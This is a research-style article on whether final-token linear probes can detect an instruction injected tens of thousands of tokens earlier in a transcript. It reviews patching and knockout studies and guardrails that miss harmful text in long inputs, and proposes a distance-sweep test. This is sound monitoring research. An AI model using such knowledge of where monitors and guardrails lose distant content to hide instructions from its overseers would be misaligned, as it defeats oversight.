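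That split partly results from how Luo and colleagues sorted the cases, which was by whether the prediction flipped, but two other tests support it. Deleting the question left predictions in the second group nearly unchanged, and swapping in key words from another question flipped predictions far more often in the first group. So the same probe depended on the earlier text in some cases and on the answer alone in others. A final-token probe for injected instructions could behave the same way, and its accuracy would not reveal this.

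### Tracing the buried instruction

Suppose the model in the running example has 32 layers, and a probe for injected instructions reads layer 20 at token 40,000. The first step is to make a matched transcript by replacing the 40-token instruction at token 3,000 with 40 tokens of ordinary web text, so that every later token stays the same and keeps its position. Say the probe scores 3 with the instruction and −1 without it, a gap of 4. If the two scores were equal, there would be no effect of the instruction to trace.

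The knockout then goes like this:

1. In layers 1 to 5, block attention from token 40,000 to the 40 tokens. Do this in both transcripts and note the gap between the two scores. Using both cancels much of the disturbance that comes from the block itself.
2. Slide the window up one layer at a time until it covers layers 16 to 20. Higher layers cannot affect a probe at layer 20.
3. As a control, repeat the procedure with 40 other tokens from the same web page.
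4. Block attention from token 40,000 to the instruction in all 20 layers at once. Any gap that remains must have come through other tokens.

If the gap shrinks from 4 to 1 when the block covers layers 11 to 15, and barely changes when it covers other layers, most of the information the probe reads travels directly from the instruction in layers 11 to 15. If the gap is still 3 after step 4, most of that information travels indirectly.

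This takes little compute because blocking the last token's attention changes only that token's activations, so the stored keys and values of the other 39,999 tokens remain valid. Testing the 16 windows in two transcripts takes 32 passes over a single token. Preventing the nearly 37,000 tokens after the instruction from attending to it, as Luo and colleagues did with their short questions, takes much more compute because the model has to recompute all of those tokens.

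Patching uses the same pair of transcripts. The names "instruction run" and "harmless run" are clearer here than the usual ones, because the "clean" run would be the one with the injection.

1. Save the activation at token 40,000 after every layer of the instruction run.
2. In the harmless run, replace the activation at token 40,000 after layer 1 with the saved one, and let layers 2 to 20 continue.
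3. Record how much of the gap the probe's score recovers.
4. Repeat for layers 2 to 20.

If recovery were 5% at layer 10 and 80% at layer 15, this would suggest that the earlier content reaches the last position in the same window of layers as the knockout suggested. Recovery at layer 20 is always 100%, because the probe there reads the copied activation itself.

Copying in the opposite direction tests whether later layers can retrieve the content from the context again. They can if the score at layer 20 is still high after one inserts the harmless activation into the instruction run at layer 15. Patching the tokens between the instruction and the end can also show which of them hold copies of the content. In many models, these are punctuation marks.

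### Where the traces mislead

Information may reach the last position even if the knockout curve is flat. Geva and colleagues note that if they block attention between two positions in one layer, information may already have passed between them in an earlier layer, which is one reason they used windows of layers. Information may also travel through a third token that the block does not cover. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) argues that distant text normally exerts its influence this way. "Beats Music is owned by" has few intermediate tokens that could carry the information, whereas the running example has 37,000 tokens in between.

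The width of the window also affects the result. When Geva and colleagues blocked the relation tokens in only one layer of GPT-2 at a time, they saw no significant change, presumably because the transfer is spread across several layers. A wide window avoids this problem but makes the timing less precise. Endy and colleagues' nine-layer window covered 37.5% of the layers in their smallest models, where it did much more damage than in larger ones.

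Blocking can also do harm unrelated to lost information. If a head gave half its weight to the instruction, blocking the instruction doubles the weight on everything else. This is harmless if most of the remaining weight is on an attention sink, but otherwise the head adds an unusual mixture to the residual stream. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that sinks received 60% of all attention weight in the model it examined. Spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off. A probe trained on normal activations may give arbitrary scores when a head's output is distorted this way.

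The measured quantity can even move in the wrong direction. When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token in Mamba-1 from drawing on itself in the last nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. They have no explanation for this. A change in a probe's score after one block is likewise weak evidence without other blocks for comparison. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which examines how a model chooses among described options, addresses this with ten kinds of block, including controls that cut other connections in the same layers.

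According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching with real activations causes less of this disturbance than setting activations to zero, because the inserted values come from a normal run. But *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the conclusions could still depend on how the prompt is corrupted and how the effect is measured. It recommends replacing tokens with other tokens rather than adding random noise. In the running example, if the replacement happened to be a polite request, it would hide any signal that the instruction shares with requests in general.

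When one head is blocked, others may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then replace part of its effect. They cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the original head appeared less than a third as important as it was. This is another case of the either-or gate, where restoring one route at a time is more informative than blocking one.

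The location can also differ between models with the same design. One bracket model that Sharma and colleagues trained from a different random start found the opening bracket in its first layer instead of its second. They also trained four models to match a verb to its subject. Blocking the link between the verb and subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three models, but the fourth also used the first layer and failed only when they blocked the link in both. A developer who has traced one model therefore can't assume that the next version moves the same content in the same layers.

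The largest gap in the evidence concerns context length. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so no experiment on it could use a context as long as the one in the running example. Factual prompts also differ from that example because the model needs information about the subject at the last position to complete the sentence. It doesn't need the invoice instruction to answer a question about a tax form.

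*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* offers some evidence that layers found at short range remain relevant at longer range. The layers whose heads attended to distant content in ordinary text were also the layers where the model read a planted item from far away. But "distant" meant at least 65 tokens away, and the comparison was between layers, not individual heads. None of these experiments tracked a probe's score across tens of thousands of tokens. A developer could do so by placing the same instruction 400, 4,000 and 37,000 tokens before the end and checking whether the gap still appears in the same layers.

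## Content carried forward and content fetched on demand

A language model could condense earlier text as it goes, with attention copying the gist of each passage into later tokens. It could also leave the content in the keys and values of the original tokens and fetch it when a later token's query matches. A final-token probe would do much better if models condense, because the property would then be present at the final token whatever the user had just asked. Content that the model fetches would be there only if something near the end of the transcript prompted the model to fetch it. Experiments have found both mechanisms, sometimes in the same model on the same sentence.

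### Sentiment stored at commas

The most direct evidence for condensing comes from a study of sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They traced the model's answer to nine attention heads. Some moved the sentiment of "incredible" and "enjoyed" directly to the last token. Others wrote it to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, and later heads read it from there. The second "movie" is therefore a summary token, an intermediate token whose activation holds information about the text before it.

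Tigges and colleagues measured how much summary tokens matter using a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, and stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Each story ends with an invitation to a gala and the words "John feels very", so the model has to predict either "excited" or "nervous". They patched in value vectors from a story with the preferences reversed and kept the attention weights fixed, since attention could otherwise have shifted away from the altered tokens.

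| Value vectors replaced | Change in the score gap between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including its comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma only | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

The commas alone mattered as much as the phrases before them. Tigges and colleagues then ended each phrase with a period and added irrelevant text after it, for example about the colour of a character's hat. With no added text, replacing the periods had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the words. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. This suggests that models rely more on summary tokens as the original text gets further away, which would favour a final-token probe. But 22 tokens is far fewer than 37,000. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of either effect, so it could keep rising while both shrink towards zero.

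Commas mattered in real text too. Tigges and colleagues tested one-sentence movie reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, so the researchers attribute nearly half of the effect to commas. The gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" shrank by 71% in the first case and 18% in the second. By that measure, commas account for about a quarter of the effect, which is still a lot for naturally occurring commas.

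### Which tokens hold the text before them

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from different kinds of token. They combined a token's activations from all layers into a single vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the text from it. On Wikipedia articles, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns and adjectives. The pattern held across OPT, Phi and Llama models. Perhaps a noun's activation has to represent the noun itself, which leaves less room for anything else. A probe that reads only one layer may recover less than this method, which uses all of them.

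Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such words from the input. On BABILong-4k, which scatters facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, removing punctuation and common function words cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 0.420 to 0.322. When GPT-4o removed only what it judged unnecessary to the meaning, accuracy fell to 0.387. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 0.373 to about 0.31 with either method. These drops are weaker evidence for condensing than the reconstruction results, because text without function words is also unlike the training data.

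Models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to solve short puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set activations to zero one layer at a time, either at the periods and question marks or at all the other tokens. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient for good performance in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

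The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence than it seems. The question mark comes last in these puzzles, so in the upper layers it should hold the answer whether or not the model uses punctuation for summaries. Another of their tests avoids this problem. They replaced the activation at the first period of one puzzle, after "Dave is nice", with the one after "Ben is purple" from another, and asked whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the new sentence about 60% of the time when the replacement was at layer 4, and about 20% at other layers. In Gemma, the replacement had almost no effect. A developer would therefore have to check whether each model has summary tokens at its punctuation marks.

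Condensing can also lose the exact wording. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify a token and its neighbours from that token's activation. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers for both that token and the ones before it. The same drop occurred at the last token of a long word, but not at other tokens.

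Feucht and colleagues think the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole name. This would fit Geva and colleagues' finding that the last token of a subject accumulates facts about it. The probes learned from ordinary text, so they may have missed wording that the model had re-encoded rather than discarded. A monitor that needs only the meaning of a phrase would lose little whether the wording was re-encoded or discarded, but one that needs the exact wording might fail. The models already knew the names in the experiment, and results may differ for an unfamiliar email address.

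### The lookback mechanism

A long document contains thousands of facts, and a model cannot tell in advance which ones it will need for a later question. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how models prepare for such questions without copying every fact forward. The experiments used short stories. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

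In a lookback, the model makes two copies of a reference, such as a mark meaning "second character". One copy, called the address, is stored at an earlier token along with some content, called the payload. The other copy, called the pointer, is stored at a later token. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because these match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload to the later one.

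In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, answering the question takes two lookbacks:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. In layers 20 to 34, the marks for Carla and the cup are at their own tokens.
2. Attention copies both marks to the token "coffee", where they serve as an address in layers 33 to 38. The payload next to them is the mark "second drink".
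3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their marks reach the last token by layer 34. These are the pointers. They match the address at "coffee", and attention brings back "second drink".
4. The last token holds "second drink" in layers 34 to 52, where it serves as a new pointer.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, this pointer matches the "second drink" mark at "coffee", and attention brings the word itself to the last token.

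Prakash and colleagues tested this account by patching in the last token's activation from another story, which had the order reversed and new drinks. The correct answer in that story was "tea", the first drink. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer to either story. The copied activation must have encoded "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

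A last-token probe for the word "coffee" at layer 45 would therefore detect little, even though the model is about to give the right answer. Layer 45 is more than halfway through the network, but the information about the word is still at the word's own token.

Content can also be hard to locate while a lookback is under way. Some of the stories included a sentence about whether one character could see what the other did. Patching that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, the answer changed only when both were patched, because changing the pointer or the address alone stops them from matching. A researcher who patched one place at a time might conclude that the information had disappeared.

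The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. The experiments used stories of a few sentences and included only those the models answered correctly, so they don't show how well lookbacks work over thousands of tokens.

Lookbacks combine condensing and fetching. The model does some of the work at "coffee", before it reaches the question, and brings the answer to the last token afterwards. Prakash and colleagues point out that the payload can contain information gathered from earlier tokens. A model could store a summary of a paragraph at its final period and fetch that summary much later.

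### Retrieval heads

Fetching is easiest to observe when a model copies text word for word. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a short passage in a long document and asked the model for it. They counted an attention head as a retrieval head at a given step if the token it attended to most was in the hidden passage and matched the token the model produced next.

Lin and colleagues found that the set of retrieval heads changed from token to token, whereas earlier work had treated it as small and fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads retrieved at an average step, and 238 of the model's 1,024 did so at least once. Switching off the heads that were retrieving at each step almost completely destroyed the model's ability to copy the passage. Switching off the same number of heads, chosen because they retrieve most often on average, did much less damage. Part of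 that difference comes from the method, which selects heads that were attending to the right token at that step. Still, a developer who traces a few well-known retrieval heads may miss the ones that matter for a given instruction.

Lin and colleagues also compared the final-layer activation at the last token with the pattern of retrieval across heads. The strongest correlation they found between combinations of the two was 0.966 for the current step, 0.931 for the next and 0.915 for the one after. The high correlation for the current step is expected because the heads had already written to that activation. The correlations for the later steps suggest that the last token holds some information about upcoming retrieval. However, they apply only to the best-matched combination and come from a task in which one retrieved token usually follows another.

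A final-token probe might detect that a model is about to copy something from far back in the context without being able to identify what. For example, a model copying an address needs only the next piece at each step, so the activation just before the answer could hold the beginning of the address while the rest is still held only around token 3,000.

### Where the attention goes

Many tokens that receive a lot of attention are attention sinks, so high attention is an unreliable way to identify summary tokens. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) trained probes on the activation at a single position to identify which of four topics a Wikipedia passage was about. At the position that received the most attention (up to 99% of it in Qwen-2.5-3B), accuracy was 0.219, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. In Mistral-7B,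 the best position for identifying the topic reached 0.415 and received less than 0.4% of the attention.

The 0.415 is weak evidence that the position held much content, because it was the best result from many combinations of layer and position and came from only 64 passages. The evidence against sinks being summaries is stronger and mostly doesn't depend on the probe. With causal attention, the first token can attend only to itself, so its activation cannot contain anything about the text that follows. Tigges and colleagues partly avoided mistaking sinks for summaries by multiplying each attention weight by the size of the value vector, which is small for a sink.

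*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* includes a census of all 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B, based on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from novels. Apart from the 60% that went to sinks, the attention was distributed as follows:

| Where the attention went | Share, excluding sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
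| Commas, articles and other function tokens at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Repeated words, sentence starts, numbers and other patterns | 11.7% |

Distant content words therefore received only about 7% of all attention. The heads that used them most effectively were in layers 15 to 22 of 32. These heads found an earlier occurrence of the current word and copied what had followed it.

The census treats distant function tokens as places where unused attention goes, like sinks, because a rule based on copying the text near them barely improved next-word predictions. But this test could easily miss a token that summarizes earlier text. For example, a comma that stores a character's dislike of parties can make "nervous" more likely even if that word doesn't appear nearby. The 17.3% could include both unused attention and attention to real summaries.

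The same work tested when models can fetch distant content. Each prompt contained a seven-digit code next to an identifying word, along with three similar decoys, and asked for the code either by that word or by a description with no content words in common. At a distance of about 1,000 tokens, Mistral-7B found the code from the description 95% of the time. At 32,000 tokens, it succeeded in 72 of 81 cases with the exact word but only 6 of 81 with the description. Llama-3.1-70B found the code from the description 75% of the time at 20,000 tokens, but at 128,000 it succeeded in none of 82 cases with the description, compared with 77 of 82 with the exact word.

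Fetching also depended on whether the model could attend to the hidden passage when it processed the identifying word in the question. Mistral-7B found the code in 75 of 81 cases when the passage became visible just before that word, but never when it became visible just after, even though the last token could attend to the passage. So a necessary step happened at that word, before the position that a final-token probe reads.

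A question about a tax form shares no words with the instruction about invoices, so the model is unlikely to fetch the instruction unless it has an attention head that responds to instructions on any subject. The experiments with codes did not test for such a head.

### What to expect at the last token

Training offers some clues about which content a model will carry forward to a late token without being asked for it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why activations contain information that later tokens use. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes features that don't help at the current token but will help later. The second is breadcrumbs, in which the features that help predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

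"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether models pre-cache, meaning that they compute information at earlier tokens because later tokens will need it. Some models were trained without letting errors at later tokens influence what the model computes at earlier ones, which prevents pre-caching. On an artificial task designed to require preparation, these models did little better than one that always answered zero. On ordinary text, preventing pre-caching barely hurt small models such as GPT-2, so they seem to rely mostly on breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current token that also happen to help later ones. The performance gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Much larger models may pre-cache more, but these experiments did not include any.

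Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions can also appear where it isn't useful. They trained a small model on moves from the board game Othello and used linear probes to read the state of the board from its activations. The model represented even squares that did not affect which moves were legal next, but the probes read those squares less accurately than the ones that did.

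By the same reasoning, topic and tone should be present at token 40,000, because they affect almost every next word. The address in the injected instruction does not help predict an answer about a tax form, and it need not be copied to token 40,000 because later tokens can attend directly to token 3,000. This suggests that properties useful for predicting what comes next tend to be present at late tokens, while an incidental fact may be absent until it becomes relevant. This is an inference from how models are trained and from experiments on short texts, and none of the work above tested it over tens of thousands of tokens.

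A small-scale version of the prediction held for spelling. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 16 models to identify properties such as the last letter of a word. They compared a sentence that only mentions the word "cat" with a prompt that asks for its last letter. They counted only accuracy above the level they measured for guesses based on simple clues, such as the word's length and which letters it contains.

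All 16 models encoded the word's last letter at the word's own tokens, whether or not the prompt asked for it. A few tokens later, at the end of the neutral sentence, about a third of the signal remained if the prompt had no worked examples, and none remained if it had three. Asking for the last letter produced a strong signal at the final token, mostly in the second half of the network, and the signal was stronger in larger models. About 70% of the improvement required asking for that specific property. Asking a different question about the word's spelling contributed only 8%.

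Distance cannot explain this loss, because the word was only a few tokens away. However, the word's first letter, and whether it contained a given letter, mostly remained decodable at the end of the neutral sentence. The next word hardly ever depends on these facts either, so usefulness for prediction is at best a rough guide to what a model carries forward.

A useful property may be decodable at the last token in only some layers. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, with characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor. They read activations just before the model's next turn. At layer 8, a linear probe had 79% accuracy in identifying which of four levels of expertise the other speaker had, but by layer 40 of 80 it was near chance. The level of the character about to speak, which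 the instructions specified, remained decodable with over 60% accuracy at every layer. The exact layers are uncertain with so few conversations, but a probe in the middle of this network would have missed the other speaker's expertise, which should affect how the model replies.

In the 40,000-token transcript, a final-token probe should easily identify the topic as accounting, but should not be able to recover the address unless the user's last message relates to it. It is harder to predict whether the probe could detect the presence of an injected instruction. If a developer has trained the model to ignore or report such instructions, their presence affects what the model should write next, so training would favour carrying that information forward. Without such training, the instruction is likely to be as incidental as the address. The prediction about the address would be wrong if probes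 could recover incidental details from thousands of tokens back equally well whether or not anything near the end of the text concerned them.

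## Measuring how far back a final-token probe can read

Two groups of researchers have tested how well a linear probe at the last token can locate a piece of text in a long prompt. Both ended every prompt with a question about that text, so their results show what a model retrieves in response to a question but provide little evidence about what the last activation contains without one.

### Finding one entry among 100

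Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, ran the first direct test, using two tasks. In one, the prompt lists 100 key-value pairs of random 36-character codes and asks for the value of one key. In the other, it contains 30 documents and a question that only one of them answers. The researchers placed the target, meaning the pair or document needed for the answer, at 11 positions from first to last. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier on the last token's activation to identify which of the 11 positions held the target. Guessing would be right 9% of the time. Each set of contents appeared with the target in all 11 positions, so the classifier could not infer the position from the target's wording.

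With the pairs, there was always a layer whose probe identified the target's position almost perfectly, even when the model's own answer was wrong. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers and reached 100% at about layer 13 of 32. Targets in the middle of the list took more layers to locate than targets at either end. Each pair is about 80 characters long, so the first one is about 8,000 characters before the question. At two characters per token, which is plausible for random codes, that is about 4,000 tokens.

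Probes had more difficulty with the documents, and did best when the answer was in a document at the start or end of the list. For documents in the middle, probe accuracy peaked at a later layer and then fell, so a probe on the last layer would miss some of what a probe on a middle layer could detect. In tests with 35 to 50 documents, the model answered correctly less often when the answer was in a position that took more layers to locate.

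At every place in both tasks, the best layer's probe was more accurate than the model's answers. Lu and colleagues say the models "know but don't tell". But the comparison favours the probe, which only has to choose among 11 places, while the model has to reproduce a 36-character code or write out the correct answer. Lu and colleagues also note that knowing where a document is differs from being able to use it.

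The location may also reach the last token before the content does. In the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced, the last token held "second drink" for many layers before it held "coffee". The document results fit this order. Most places were easiest to identify around layer 18, but the probability of the correct answer, measured with the logit lens, peaked at layer 31. A probe might therefore locate an entry at a layer where the last activation does not yet contain the entry's content.

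### Models with a fixed-size memory

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 21 models. Six were transformers, and nine were state-space models or close relatives, such as Mamba, whose layers carry a running state instead of using attention. The other six were hybrids that combine both kinds of layer. The prompts were shorter, with 35 pairs or 13 documents, and the probes chose among 11 positions for the pairs and 7 for the documents. The table gives average accuracy at each model's best layer, excluding one much larger transformer.

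| Model type | Pairs, central place | Pairs, last place | Documents, central place | Documents, last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 88.2% | Over 90% | 51.7% | Over 90% |
| State-space models | 40.7% | Over 90% | 15.2% | Over 90% |
| Hybrids | 98.2% | At least 97.3% | 43.2% | 87.5% |
| Guessing | 9.1% | 9.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

For a document in the middle, the state-space models were practically at chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 14.6% and 15.1% on the same task.

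Accuracy also depended on the layer. It peaked before the output layer for every model on both tasks, usually between one third and two thirds of the way through the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe for pairs was still 99.8% accurate at the last layer, but the accuracy of the probe for documents fell from 75.8% at its best layer to 51.9% at the last.

Part of the dip in the middle may come from how the test is set up. Lu and colleagues found that in the middle layers, activations for successive places lie in order along a path. A probe can therefore mistake a central entry for either of its two neighbours, while the last entry has only one. If activations were equally noisy, the last entry would produce half as many errors. For transformers on pairs, this alone would raise accuracy from 88.2% in the middle to about 94% for the last entry, so their dip may not reflect a loss of information.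 For state-space models on documents, it would raise accuracy from 15.2% to only about 58%, far below the more than 90% they reached.

Training can also produce a real dip in recall. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. GPT-2 models that had to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly. When they also had to recall just the last few words, they became worse at recalling the middle of the list. A developer therefore can't assume that two models will be weak at the same positions.

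The state-space models' larger deficit has a structural explanation. A transformer's store of keys and values grows in proportion to the text, as *L$^2$M* (2025) points out, whereas a recurrent state is the same size after 100 tokens as after 100,000. In Mamba-2, the update at each token t is roughly:

new state = a(t) × old state + what token t writes

The factor a(t) is between 0 and 1, so the contribution of an earlier token j shrinks as it is multiplied by each later factor. If every factor were 0.999, 37% of the contribution would remain after 1,000 tokens, and less than 10⁻¹⁶ after 37,000. The model computes each factor from the current input, so it can keep the factor near 1 while it processes irrelevant text. But it has to compress all 35 pairs into the state before the question can affect what it keeps, while a transformer can still attend to the right pair's keys and values when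 it processes the question.

A few attention layers largely remove the deficit for pairs. Hoang and colleagues compared Mamba2-2.7B with a version trained on the same text that has attention in 6 of its 64 blocks. At the best layer, attention raised accuracy on pairs from 79.8% to 99.9%, and at the last layer from 55.1% to 90.8%.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) shows how recurrent and attention layers divide this work in the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. Three recurrent layers prepare a representation of the request at the last token, and the next attention layer uses it to form the query that finds the right entry. The researchers took two prompts with the same eight pairs but different questions, and copied those three layers' output at the last token from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then gave the answer to the first prompt's question. Since the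 pairs were the same, the request alone determined which value the model fetched.

### What remains when nothing asks

A comparable prompt in the running example would end by asking where the transcript mentions forwarding invoices. A monitor usually lacks that cue, because the user's last message is about something else. The label also differs, because Lu and colleagues and Hoang and colleagues asked which of several places held an entry that was always present, while a monitor has to determine whether an instruction is present. Some other experiments are closer to a monitor's situation.

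The final token's activation can contain information unrelated to the question being asked. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether a picture contained a particular object, and probed the activation that produces the first word of the answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes identified that object's shape perfectly and properties of the other objects with 65% to 87% accuracy (chance is 50%). In photographs, they detected whether a person was present with 94% accuracy when the question was about something else. But the question was about the same picture, and the prompts were short.

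Safety guardrails, models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, are an intermediate case. A guardrail classifies the text at the last token, and its template always contains, in effect, the question of whether the text is unsafe, without naming a particular harm. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrails. As the total length rose from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmful cases detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. When copies of the harmful passage filled the whole text instead, detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the first drop therefore came from the harmful passage making up a smaller share of the text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) likewise found that models missed more harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew.

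In six of the guardrails, Chen and colleagues also measured the last token's attention to the harmful passage. It fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the text became 128 times longer. Asking a general question about safety apparently does not guarantee that evidence from far back in the text reaches the last token, at least in models trained mostly on short text.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides the closest evidence on what models retain when they aren't asked a question. Wang and Reid gave models a list of 80 words and used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words the model is poised to produce. They counted how many earlier words appeared in the lens's top five at any layer, averaged over the last quarter of the list. The residual stream held 2.1 such words in the transformer Pythia-2.8B, and earlier work found 0.7 in Qwen3.6-27B.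 The recurrent states of three Mamba models held between 5.9 and 7.5, while the same models' residual streams held one or fewer.

These counts probably understate what a probe could find, because a trained probe can use traces too weak to appear among the top five words. Still, they suggest that an ordinary final-token probe on a Mamba model reads from the wrong place. The recurrent state at the last token holds more of the earlier text, and probing it also takes only a single reading.

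The final token's activation probably retains only the gist of distant text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a small transformer on 32-token strings with a known hierarchical structure. Near the end of a string, the activation contained one code for the previous two tokens, another for the four before those, and a third for the eight before those, so the summary was coarser for more distant text. In Gemma 2 9B, activations in deeper layers also stayed similar over longer stretches of real text. This could be because the topic hadn't changed, so it does not prove that activations retain information about a topic after the text has switched to another.

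### A distance sweep

To measure unprompted retention, a developer can keep the evidence fixed and vary how much unrelated text follows it. For injected instructions, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Write at least 500 instructions of about 40 tokens. Pair each with a harmless passage of the same length and on the same subject.
2. After each one, add 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 37,000 tokens of unrelated text. Both members of a pair get the same text.
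3. End every transcript with the same neutral message, such as a request for help with a tax form, followed by the same turn markers. The probe reads the last of these tokens.
4. Divide the pairs into training, validation and test sets, keeping all versions of a pair together and using different filler documents in each set.
5. Train a probe on distances of up to 1,000 tokens, choose its layer on the validation set, and test it at every distance.
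6. Train another probe separately at each of the longer distances.
7. Repeat the training with shuffled labels, and train a simple word-count classifier on the text alone.

The identical ending matters because the last activation depends heavily on the most recent words. If the ending differed between the two classes, a probe could score well without any information from further back. For the same reason, the developer should run the word-count classifier on only the text after the instruction. That text is identical within each pair, so an AUROC clearly above 0.5 means a mistake in the data. Running the classifier on the whole transcript shows how well vocabulary alone distinguishes the instructions, a shortcut that needs separate controls.

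Caching reduces the compute needed for the sweep, because the model processes the longest version of a transcript only once. For each chosen distance, the developer reuses the keys and values stored up to that point and runs the model only on the neutral ending. Five readings therefore take little more compute than one.

With 500 test transcripts in each class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.018, so a result of 0.53 could easily be due to chance. Measuring detection at a false-positive rate of 1% takes more data, because only five of 500 harmless transcripts would lie above the threshold.

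Adding filler after the instruction also lengthens the transcript, so the sweep has to separate distance from total length. One set of transcripts can keep the total at 40,000 tokens and move the instruction. Another can keep 1,000 tokens after the instruction and vary the amount of text before it. Suppose the AUROC is 0.95 with 1,000 tokens on each side of the instruction, but 0.75 with 38,000 before it and 1,000 after. Distance cannot explain the drop, because it is the same in both cases. Filling the extra length with more instructions, as Chen and colleagues did with harmful passages, would show whether the instruction's small share of the text caused the drop.

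Text placed before the evidence can lower a model's accuracy substantially. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a model that reads a document once and outputs a decision. On 1,800-token documents, its accuracy was 60.5% when the evidence came first and 38.4% when 100 tokens of boilerplate came before the evidence.

The effect of position can also reverse with length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports on small models trained on 96-token contexts. At that length, they were better at finding answers near the beginning. At 768 tokens, the standard model's accuracy rose from about 21% for answers in the first tenth of the context to about 42% for those in the last tenth. Picking an arbitrary value from the context would score 25%, so the model was not retrieving the earliest answers. A sweep limited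 to short transcripts could therefore misidentify which positions are hardest to read.

### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. They are AUROCs, first for the probe trained on short distances and then for a new probe trained at 37,000 tokens.

| 0 tokens after | 1,000 after | 37,000 after | New probe at 37,000 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | The model carries the property forward without being asked |
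| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.93 | The property is still linearly decodable, but in a different direction |
| 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.54 | The trace fades with distance |
| 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | The trace disappears soon after the instruction |
| 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | The probe fails even without filler, so the sweep reveals nothing about distance |

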